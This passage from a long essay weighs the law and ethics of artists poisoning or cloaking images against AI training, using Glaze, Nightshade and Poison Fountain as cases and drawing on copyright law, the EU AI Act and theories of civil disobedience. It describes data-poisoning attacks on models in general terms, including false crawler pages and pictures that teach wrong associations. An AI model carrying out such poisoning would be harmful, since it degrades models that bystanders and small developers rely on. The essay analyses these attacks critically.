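American courts once disagreed about whether breaking a website's terms of service could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* describes how the law also came to be used to sue people who had broken such terms. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court chose a narrower reading, under which misusing information that one is allowed to access isn't hacking. That ruling concerned access, so it doesn't settle questions about the separate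 offence of causing damage.

Interfering with an AI model can still be a breach of contract. The Monash academics say it would probably break the developer's terms. But those terms bind only people who have accepted them, and an artist who posts on a personal website may never have used the developer's service. Artists are more likely to have a contract with the social media site where they post. If the site's rules forbid interference with its systems, it can remove their pictures or close their account, which is much more likely than a prison sentence.

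A developer could also sue under the CFAA. It would usually have to show at least $5,000 in losses, which can include the cost of investigating the damage and restoring the model. It has two years to sue from the act or from discovering the damage, so an old picture could in theory lead to a new lawsuit. Other possible claims include interference with contracts. All these claims, including those under the CFAA, require the developer to link the damage to particular people, and most artists have too little money to be worth suing.

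Someone hurt by a poisoned model might sue the developer instead. In 2018, Siva Kumar and colleagues considered a similar case, in which a drone crashes because an adversarial input fooled it. They couldn't say who would be liable, partly because there was no industry standard for protecting against such inputs. UBC Allard School of Law's *Protective Poison*, which considers Nightshade under Canadian copyright law, raises the argument that AI companies are responsible for the accuracy of their own models. It also warns that the public will have to put up with unreliable models if the companies fail to keep them accurate.

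### What the EU requires of developers

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers, not on the people who poison their data, and those duties apply even if the poisoning was illegal. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change how they behave. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and adversarial inputs. Article 10 requires the training data for these systems to be as free of errors as possible.

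High-risk systems include many that identify people by their faces, choose job applicants or control critical infrastructure, as well as safety components in some regulated products. The list doesn't include ordinary image generators or content moderation as such. Cars mostly come under separate vehicle rules. The poisoning duty therefore doesn't directly cover most of the systems that artists' pictures are likely to reach. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a broader cybersecurity duty since August 2025.

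The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month. Until the date that applies to its system, a developer of a high-risk system has no duty under Article 15 to check its data for poison.

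### Is a cloak a lock?

Copyright law may also protect the cloak. Section 1201 of the American copyright statute forbids circumventing "a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Circumventing includes removing or impairing the measure, as purification does to a cloak. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) wrote that applying Glaze "likely qualifies" as a measure to control access, but left open whether section 1201 applies. They are computer scientists defending their own tool, and the argument has serious problems.

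The main obstacle to treating a cloak as an access control under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act is that it doesn't stop anyone from getting the picture. Under the statute, a measure controls access if people need to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. A password does this, but a Glazed drawing opens like any other file, and there is no authorized way to unlock it. The cloak protects the artist's style, which copyright doesn't cover.

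Judges have already rejected a weaker claim of this kind. The publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had circumvented its robots.txt files. The court compared such a file to a sign asking people to "keep off the grass" (quoted in Goldman, *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*). Three days later, in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Judge Stein (2025) refused to let Ziff Davis revise the claim, because the files only work if a crawler's developer chooses to obey them. A cloak is better than a robots.txt file in this respect, since it affects a model whether or not the developer cooperates.

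Other rulings give artists a little more hope. *This Week in the "DMCA Eating Copyright Law"* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a Californian case about YouTube videos that anyone can watch. The judge let the claim proceed because YouTube allegedly uses technical measures to prevent downloading. According to Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims*, opponents of such claims say these measures control copying rather than access. The difference matters because section 1201 bans supplying tools to get around a copy control, but not getting around one.

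In July 2026, two federal judges disagreed about SearchGuard, the system Google uses to keep bots away from its search results. SerpApi, which sells scraped results, allegedly got past it by imitating human visitors. In California, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's lawsuit because SearchGuard didn't protect copyrighted work in the way the law requires, but she let Google try to revive some of its claims, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026). By the end of the month, Judge Paul Engelmayer had let Reddit sue SerpApi and the AI company Perplexity over the same system, finding that it did control access (MLex, *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI*, 2026). In October, another California judge let YouTubers continue a lawsuit against ByteDance over videos it allegedly scraped for AI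 training, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*.

All of these systems try to keep a bot from getting a file, so even the judges who favoured the plaintiffs would have to extend their reasoning to protect a cloak. Federal appeal courts disagree about whether a plaintiff can sue over circumvention alone, but the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, allows it, according to Vandevelde, Samplin and colleagues (2026), in *The Article III Standing Problem for AI Scraping Anti-Circumvention Claims*. If a judge there did protect cloaks, an artist might win without proving that AI training infringes copyright.

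Such a ruling would also have drawbacks. Section 1201 restricts the supply of tools made mainly for circumvention, so researchers who publish code for removing cloaks could face lawsuits. Websites that clean uploads to check for malicious perturbations would need their users' permission, though they could probably get it through their terms of service.

European law may be slightly more favourable. The European Union's *Directive 2001/29/EC* (2001) requires member states to protect effective technological measures against people who know, or should know, that they are circumventing them. Its definition covers measures that restrict unauthorized acts, not just access, and includes "encryption, scrambling or other transformation of the work". A cloak transforms the work, but the measure must also achieve its protective purpose, and a developer could point to the evidence that cloaks are easy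 to remove. A developer who automatically resizes or cleans every picture may also not know that any were cloaked.

### Can a cloak say no?

European copyright law generally lets people copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, if they have lawful access. A copyright owner can opt out under Article 4 of a 2019 directive by expressly reserving this right "in an appropriate manner", for example by machine-readable means. The opt-out doesn't bind research organizations that mine works for scientific purposes. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations.

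Shan and colleagues thought that applying Glaze was probably also an explicit opt-out. A German appeal court's decision about LAION offers some support. According to Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*, the court held that whether something is machine-readable depends on the technology of the time, and software such as LightShed can recognize some cloaks. But detecting a cloak doesn't show what the artist objects to, which may be only imitation of their style and not other kinds of analysis. A cloak is also meant to be hard to notice, which is unusual for an express statement.

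A written reservation is much safer, and the artist can put it in the picture file. The law firm Garrigues recommends this for people without their own website, because robots.txt has no effect on a picture sent by email or messaging app. A standard set of photo metadata has a field for data mining, though some websites delete metadata from uploads. An artist who fills in the field can also cloak the picture, which gives some protection against people who ignore the legal objection.

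Developers and artists still lack a single agreed format for these objections. Wolters Kluwer lists several competing formats and describes a European Commission consultation on which ones to recognize. A Hungarian court has asked the EU's highest court questions about AI and copyright in a case between the publisher Like Company and Google. According to vLex's *AI And The Redefinition Of Law In Code*, the questions include how owners can reserve their rights effectively when AI models take in so much online material.

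## Civil disobedience, self-defence or attack

Some supporters of the artists' tools call using them civil disobedience or self-defence. Security researchers routinely call poisoning an attack, and OpenAI seems to have called it abuse. Civil disobedience is normally open, so anyone who uses that term has to explain why the poisoned pictures carry no warning. Those who call it self-defence have to explain what happens to a model's other users, since self-defence normally affects only the person doing the harm.

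### Rawls's definition

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known definition of civil disobedience in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), excerpted on the web page *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*. He defined it as "a public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually done to change the law or government policy. He had in mind a mostly just society in which the protesters accept the constitution and appeal to the majority's sense of justice.

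People engaged in civil disobedience may break a different law from the one they oppose, for instance by trespassing. They give fair notice, act openly and accept the legal penalty, which helps convince others that they are sincere. They can't act only for themselves or their own group, and must appeal to principles that most people share. Rawls also thought that civil disobedience could warn people but not threaten them.

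| Criterion | Cloaked picture | Nightshade picture | False pages for crawlers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary to law | Probably not | Possibly, if the artist wants to damage a model | Quite possibly |
| Public, with fair notice | Rarely for a particular picture | Rarely for a particular picture | Sometimes, through robots.txt |
| Nonviolent | Yes | Yes, though it may damage property | Yes, though faulty code could lead to injuries |
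| Conscientious | Often | Often | Often |
| Appeals to shared principles of justice | Partly, but it mainly protects the artist's own work | More so, if the artist wants consent and pay for everyone | Depends on the website owner |
| Aims to change law or policy | Seldom | Partly, by making unlicensed training more expensive | Seldom |
| Accepts the penalty | There is probably none | Untested | Untested |

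Cloaking an image does not meet this definition of civil disobedience, mainly because it is probably legal. Glazing a drawing is closer to joining a boycott, and an artist needs no special justification for it, though the ordinary duty not to harm people still applies. The practices most likely to break the law come closer to civil disobedience, but they need much more justification.

All three practices have trouble with openness. Anyone can read Nightshade's user guide, and many artists say publicly that they use it, but a poisoned picture works best if the developer doesn't recognize it. If an artist states on a web page that every picture there is poisoned, a developer who reads the note will probably leave the pictures out of training. The note defeats the artist's purpose only if the artist wants to break the model, rather than just keep the pictures out. It still carries some risk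 for an honest artist, because a developer could clean the pictures and use them anyway.

This test is unfair to artists who use cloaks. Labelling a picture as Glazed mainly helps imitators, who then know to clean it first, so even an artist who only wants protection has a good reason not to label it.

Website owners who list a trap in robots.txt give a kind of notice. According to Zhang and colleagues, Poison Fountain's developer also announces the service on Reddit. But the insider who explained the project to the press stayed anonymous, and anonymous people can't show that they accept the penalty.

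Nightshade also works partly as a threat. According to VentureBeat, its developers told artists that it puts a "small incremental price" on each picture a company takes without permission. Rawls distinguished civil disobedience from militancy. Militants consider the whole system unjust, use disruption to force a change, and may try to avoid punishment. Rawls thought militancy was sometimes justifiable but didn't discuss when. "Militant" describes the makers of Poison Fountain, who want to damage machine intelligence, much better than it describes an illustrator who wants companies to ask first and pay.

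### Have artists run out of other options?

Rawls set three main conditions for people who do break the law. They should be protesting against a serious and clear injustice. Their ordinary appeals to the political majority should have failed. And if many groups have equally good reasons to disobey, they should limit their combined disobedience to avoid serious disorder.

Rawls used "clear injustice" mostly to mean a violation of equal basic liberties, such as denying a minority the right to vote or own property. He thought people should normally leave economic questions to politics, because reasonable people disagree about them and self-interest easily distorts their judgement. Artists' complaints belong partly to each category, since taking someone's work without consent resembles a violation of property rights, but losing commissions to a cheaper competitor is an economic harm. Courts also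 still disagree about whether training on copyrighted pictures is legal, so it is hard to call such training an injustice that everyone can recognize.

The second condition is closer. Companies have given artists reason to distrust voluntary opt-outs. OpenAI would not say how many people had completed its opt-out process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Dall-E 3 Is Stoking an Artist Revolt Against AI Scraping*. Nightshade's developers called opt-out lists "unverifiable and unenforceable" in a statement quoted by MediaNama (2024). But these appeals were to companies, and Rawls was writing about failed appeals to the public and its representatives. Glaze came out seven months after Stable Diffusion, before legislators could reasonably have dealt with the problem.

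More than three years of slow lawsuits have strengthened the artists' case. Rawls didn't require people to exhaust every legal option, only to have good reason to think that more attempts would be fruitless. But the public may still be open to persuasion. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI.

The third condition raises a problem that artists seldom discuss. Writers, programmers, photographers and musicians can make much the same complaint about scraping, and if they all poisoned what they published, they would also damage the archives that historians, researchers and small search engines use. Rawls suggested that such groups agree on how much each of them will do. So far, protesters have mostly coordinated to make their poison more effective rather than to limit its use.

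### Brownlee, Scheuerman and Delmas

Later philosophers have criticized almost every part of Rawls's account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* describes several who accept protests against private organizations, such as banks and laboratories, and so would not object to one against an AI company. Others point out that people who fight their own oppression have something to gain, so on this view an illustrator's interest in keeping her job doesn't count against her.

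According to the encyclopedia, Kimberley Brownlee thinks a protest can be civil if the protesters sincerely want to reach an audience and take part in public debate. They may act secretly at first, as long as they take responsibility later. Brownlee could accept the secrecy of an artist who posts poisoned drawings for a year, then publishes a list of them with an essay explaining why. She would have more trouble with an artist who never tells anyone, because she thinks hiding an act of refusal casts doubt on the person's sincerity.

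Nightshade's purpose is a bigger obstacle on her account, because the encyclopedia lists her among those who think civil disobedients should persuade and not coerce. Nightshade is meant to make unlicensed training more expensive, which can change a company's behaviour without changing anyone's mind. Martin Luther King Jr., by contrast, argued after the Montgomery bus boycott that appeals to conscience also needed "some form of constructive coercive power". Andrew Sabl similarly describes civil disobedience as a way to raise an opponent's costs without undermining the basic functions of the state. Nightshade fits this description quite well, as long as it damages commercial generators and not public services.

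William Scheuerman keeps Rawls's idea that civil disobedience shows respect for the law, but interprets it less strictly. He counts Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance as civil disobedience because Snowden, though he took the documents secretly, later identified himself and explained his reasons. Scheuerman also doubts that protesters have to accept punishment when they could face very long sentences, which is relevant to poisoning because hacking laws have long maximum sentences. He allows minor damage to property if it clearly relates to the message, as when pacifists hammer on the nose cones of warheads. Poisoning that stops an image generator from drawing dragons correctly might qualify if the developer can repair it cheaply, but forcing a small project to retrain its whole model probably wouldn't.

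Several scholars, including Scheuerman, have considered how these ideas apply online. One of their main examples is the denial-of-service attack, in which many computers send a website so many requests that it stops working. Some scholars compare the attack to a sit-in when every participant volunteers a computer, but the comparison is much weaker if the organizers use other people's computers without permission.

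The same distinction is useful for poisoning. Artists who alter their own drawings are using their own work, while someone who posts poison in the comments on other people's websites, or buys an expired domain to replace another person's pictures, uses other people's property and reputations.

Candice Delmas prefers not to stretch civil disobedience to cover every protest that people approve of. She uses "uncivil disobedience" for principled lawbreaking that is secret, evasive, violent or offensive, including sabotage, leaks and hacktivism, and argues that some of it may still be justifiable. Of the three accounts, hers seems the most accurate for illegal poisoning, because it doesn't require treating hidden damage as public speech.

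One of Delmas's examples is tree-spiking, in which activists drive spikes into trees to stop companies from cutting them down. Their main aim is to protect the trees, and any message is secondary, much as Nightshade is mainly meant to keep pictures out of training. A spike can injure a sawmill worker who had no say in the logging. Warning the company reduces that danger and may still save the tree. Similarly, an artist who labels poisoned pictures reduces the danger to others and may still keep the pictures out of training.

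Delmas also thinks that private acts of refusal can become a kind of protest when enough people join in. A single cloaked drawing doesn't communicate an objection to anyone, but companies and governments can see from the 13 million downloads of Glaze and Nightshade that many people object, whether or not the tools work.

### Protecting your own work

Many artists have a simpler reason to use the tools. "Artists need a way to be able to exist online", Karla Ortiz told ABC News. The Glaze Project describes Glaze as protection for the years that laws and regulations may take to catch up. Zakuga, an artist quoted by Scientific American, plans to keep using both tools as long as possible and calls them "the best solution we have now".

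People usually accept self-defence as a justification when someone who faces a wrong uses no more force than necessary and directs it at the wrongdoer. Cloaking easily meets this standard. It mainly affects people who train on an artist's cloaked pictures, and the effect ends when they stop using them. The artist doesn't have to prove that copying a style is wrong, because nobody has a general duty to help competitors imitate them.

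According to The Week, Zhao compared Nightshade to putting hot sauce in your lunch so that nobody steals it from the office fridge. The comparison fits a cloak better, because a cloak affects the company that takes the picture. A company that trains on poisoned pictures can pass the harm on to its users, like a thief who sells the lunch to customers. The company deserves most of the blame if users are harmed, but the person who poisoned the pictures knew that the company had users.

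Self-defence also covers only harm that someone can still prevent. Nightshade can't remove old pictures from a company's servers, so poisoning new ones to punish the company is retaliation. Outsiders have to infer the motive from what the artist poisons. Someone who poisons drawings they would have posted anyway is protecting those drawings, but someone who generates 10,000 pictures just for crawlers to collect has nothing in them to protect. False web pages are harder to judge because they can serve as decoys that keep a crawler away from the real ones.

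A narrow target makes the defence more convincing. Dilworth, whose method disguises writing style by replacing letters, says it is meant to disrupt only software that identifies authors. Glaze has a similarly limited purpose. Poison Fountain is less targeted because its errors could reach any model trained on the web, including one whose developer agrees with the artists.

### Misleading the powerful

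The media scholar Finn Brunton and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum have defended obfuscation, which means adding misleading or confusing information to make collected data less useful. For instance, people might fill in a website profile with false details or trade accounts with each other, as *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes. Brunton and Nissenbaum mainly defend obfuscation for people who have little power over those who collect their data and can't easily refuse the collection or find out what happens to the data.

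Most illustrators are weak compared with a large AI company. They can't inspect its training data, and they would lose clients if they left the web. But a poisoned picture may also reach a university group with less money and legal help than a successful illustrator.

Vincent and colleagues warn that the people best able to poison data are machine-learning researchers and other technical experts, who are already fairly privileged. They could act for people with less power, and Glaze began with an artist's request. Poison Fountain is a harder case because nobody seems to have asked its members to speak for artists or the public.

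Another objection to obfuscation is that it is dishonest. Nightshade can be defended fairly well against this, because its pictures mislead only software. Poison Fountain's text would mislead a person who read and believed it, so it is much closer to lying. ShieldFont falls between the two, because it can mislead blind readers but not sighted ones.

### Poisoning as a strike

Vincent and colleagues wrote before image generators became popular, but they anticipated much of the dispute. They use "data leverage" to mean the power people have over technology companies because the companies need their data. People can use this power by withholding data (a "data strike"), poisoning it, or giving it to a competitor.

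They see poisoning as the most ethically difficult of these because it involves deception and affects other users. Their example is a person who lies on a dating site, which may protect that person's privacy but gives everyone else worse matches. They also warn that poisoning could damage systems that help disabled people, block hate speech or support medical decisions.

If a company detects the poisoned pictures and deletes them, the protest becomes a data strike. This suits an artist who only wants to keep pictures out of training, but it puts very little pressure on a large company. Suppose a model's error is proportional to N^−0.1, where N is the number of training pictures. This formula is invented, but extra data usually helps less and less in this way. If a company with 600 million pictures loses six million, its error rises by only about 0.1%. If the artists give the same six million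 to a competitor that has one million, the competitor's error falls by about 18%.

Vincent and colleagues recommend considering this third option because it can help a small competitor without damaging anyone's model. Artists could, for example, license their work to a company that asks for consent and pays. That wouldn't satisfy artists who object to image generators altogether, and a better competitor might still take artists' commissions. The competitor also may not worry a large company that has more money and loyal customers.

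Other researchers have treated people's influence over software as an engineering or mathematical problem. Vincent and colleagues build on earlier work about "protective optimisation technologies", which help people harmed by an automated system to contest or subvert it, sometimes with methods borrowed from data poisoning. For example, residents might feed false traffic reports to a navigation app that sends too many cars down their street. Its designers optimised the app for drivers, and the residents are trying to make it respond to their interests as well.

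Research on algorithmic collective action examines how large and how well coordinated a group must be to steer a model through its members' data. Members may plant a pattern in their data, such as a particular word or combination of songs, or remove one that the model would otherwise learn. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) notes that even a small coordinated group can steer a system, but that most of this research assumes the company trains on the group's data. The paper instead studies perturbations that users add when they submit data to a finished model. According to *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026), privacy methods used in training can make collective action less effective. This makes sense, because those methods limit how much a model can learn from any one person.

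Collective action doesn't have to make a system worse. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) examines what happens when a group makes small changes to its data to influence a music recommender. Recommendations stayed largely the same for listeners inside and outside the group. In an optimistic scenario, where the group drew attention to an artist who was already becoming popular, the recommender improved. Nightshade, by contrast, makes a model worse for its users by teaching it something false, such as producing a cow when they ask for a car.

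A strike also needs a demand, and someone who can call it off. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes resistance, which means getting around or disrupting a system, from contestation, which means demanding something from whoever is responsible for it. The paper examines 43 cases of contestation, including the student protests that made the British government withdraw an algorithm for grading school-leaving exams. Even successful campaigns often won only part of what they wanted, or lost it again later. One factor that affected the outcome was whether people could easily see the harm and trace it to a particular system.

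By this distinction, posting a poisoned picture is resistance, while Ortiz's lawsuit is contestation. The two can support each other. The Glaze team wants to get AI companies to negotiate fair pay, according to 80 Level's *OpenAI Describes Artists' Use of Glaze & Nightshade as "Abuse"*. But unlike a trade union, which can end a strike on the day it reaches an agreement, artists can't recall poisoned pictures that other people have already saved. At most, they can supply clean copies to companies that agree to pay. The poisoned copies would remain in old archives and could still affect a developer with no part in the dispute.

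### The case for calling it an attack

Security researchers use "attack" for the method, whatever the motive. Shan and colleagues call Nightshade a poisoning attack, and they are clearly not hostile to artists. The word is correct in this technical sense, but it leaves open whether the attack is wrong.

Critics who use "attack" as a moral judgement start with the people who use the model. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) argues that poisoned training data harms users and society as well as the company. A teacher who pays for an image generator, for example, didn't scrape anyone's portfolio. Small developers are also likely to suffer more than large ones.

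Secrecy makes the harm worse, since nobody can avoid a fault they don't know about. In Stuff, Claire Tanner and two other Monash University researchers express some sympathy for poisoning but warn against trusting AI too much. Such trust is a much bigger problem with false text and code than with Nightshade, because someone who asks for a picture of a car will notice if they get a cow, but may install a program without noticing that its logic is reversed.

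Some researchers reject poisoning entirely. Gyevnár and colleagues, who used doctored datasets to mislead AI research agents, keep the data behind a password and say that they do not advocate this kind of poisoning "under any circumstances". They were thinking of scientific fraud, where false data could affect everyone who relies on the results. The reasons for such a strict rule are weaker when painters alter their own watercolours.

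So far the case rests mostly on potential harm. An AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, classifies artists' poisoning as an "AI Hazard", meaning it could plausibly cause harm. OECD's *Artists Use Data Poisoning to Sabotage AI Image Generators* (2023) says the article behind the entry reported no actual harm. That was before Nightshade's public release, but no confirmed case of harm has followed.

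AI companies have said very little. Meta, Google, Stability AI and OpenAI did not reply when MIT Technology Review asked them about Nightshade in October 2023, according to a copy of the article published by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. For a later article, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was always working to make its systems "more robust against this type of abuse". 80 Level, a website for digital artists, took this to mean that OpenAI regards using Glaze and Nightshade as abuse, and that the tools work.

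The first conclusion is plausible, although 80 Level itself reports that the spokesperson refused to discuss data poisoning directly. The second doesn't follow, because a company can object to attempted sabotage even if it has no effect. It's also impossible to tell from one sentence whether OpenAI objects to cloaks, which don't affect its other users, as much as to poison.

### Nobody has to scrape

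Supporters reply to most of these objections that a developer can avoid the poison by not taking the pictures. According to MediaNama, the Nightshade team told artists that its goal was "not to break models" but to make training on unlicensed data more expensive. A company that licenses its pictures or respects opt-outs should have little to fear, while one that collects everything it can find has chosen to take the risk and pass it on to its customers.

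This is a good reply to a large company that ignored a clear refusal. It works less well when the developer followed the rules. If a fan copies a Nightshade picture to another website without the artist's notice, a careful developer may collect it in good faith. A social media company may have permission to train on users' posts under terms they accepted, even if most never read them. Nightshade affects all of these developers in the same way.

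The reply also doesn't help the model's users, who can't check where its training data came from. The developer is still responsible for testing what it sells, but it can share the blame with whoever poisoned the images if each could have prevented the harm. If a shop sells stolen food without inspecting it, and someone knowingly left something harmful in that food, both have behaved badly.

Zhao has acknowledged that people could misuse the technique, but said they would need thousands of poisoned pictures to do real damage to the largest models, according to AIPressRoom's *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI*. If he is right, artists would also need thousands of pictures to put real pressure on those models. Supporters can't easily argue that Nightshade is strong enough to change what companies do but too weak to hurt anyone else.

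Tanner and her colleagues compare data poisoning to labour sabotage, such as hotel workers putting salt in the sugar bowls or farm workers breaking machinery. They argue that poisoning may be an ethical form of civil disobedience if governments allow AI companies to violate people's rights. They list preventing mass unemployment, protecting elections and reducing child abuse as possible aims, and quote Rawls's view that civil disobedience can help stabilize a constitutional system.

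The comparison with sabotage is better than the one with civil disobedience. A worker who secretly puts salt in a sugar bowl puts pressure on the employer but also spoils a guest's coffee, and Nightshade harms bystanders in the same way. The larger aims also don't justify much without some reason to think that poisoning would achieve them. Making an image generator draw dragons badly might help an artist negotiate, but it won't protect an election. Without that requirement, the aim of preventing mass unemployment could excuse almost any damage.

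### What changes the answer

Two people could post the same poisoned picture of a dragon and deserve different judgements. An illustrator can reasonably call it self-defence if she poisons only her own work, says so on her website, includes an opt-out in each file and offers to license clean copies. Someone who uploads thousands of poisoned, generated dragons to a free image library under false names, knowing that schools and small developers use it, is attacking whoever uses the library.

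It also matters which word people poison. Successfully poisoning "dragon" gives some users disappointing fantasy art, while poisoning "melanoma" could mislead a model that helps people decide whether to see a doctor. No artist needs to do that to protect a portfolio, and only an extraordinarily serious cause could justify it. Proportion also depends on how hard the fault is to repair, because one that a developer can find and fix in an afternoon does less harm than one that requires retraining the model.

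Openness deserves less weight than Rawls gave it, at least for acts that are legal and affect almost no bystanders. Secretly cloaking images, which only frustrates an imitator, is easier to defend than an announced campaign to corrupt every model trained on the web. Openness becomes important when an act may harm bystanders, because a warning lets them avoid the harm and lets the public judge the protesters' reasons.

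The alternatives available to artists may change the answer most over time. Artists can already put their work behind a login page, but Scientific American notes that this limits their audience. Zhao, Zheng and the computer scientist Gautam Kamath think artists will need clearer copyright law and new legislation in the long run. If regulators fined developers who ignored an opt-out stored in an image file, artists would have a way to refuse without making anyone's model worse. They could still cloak their work against people who break the rules, but their case for poisoning would be much weaker.
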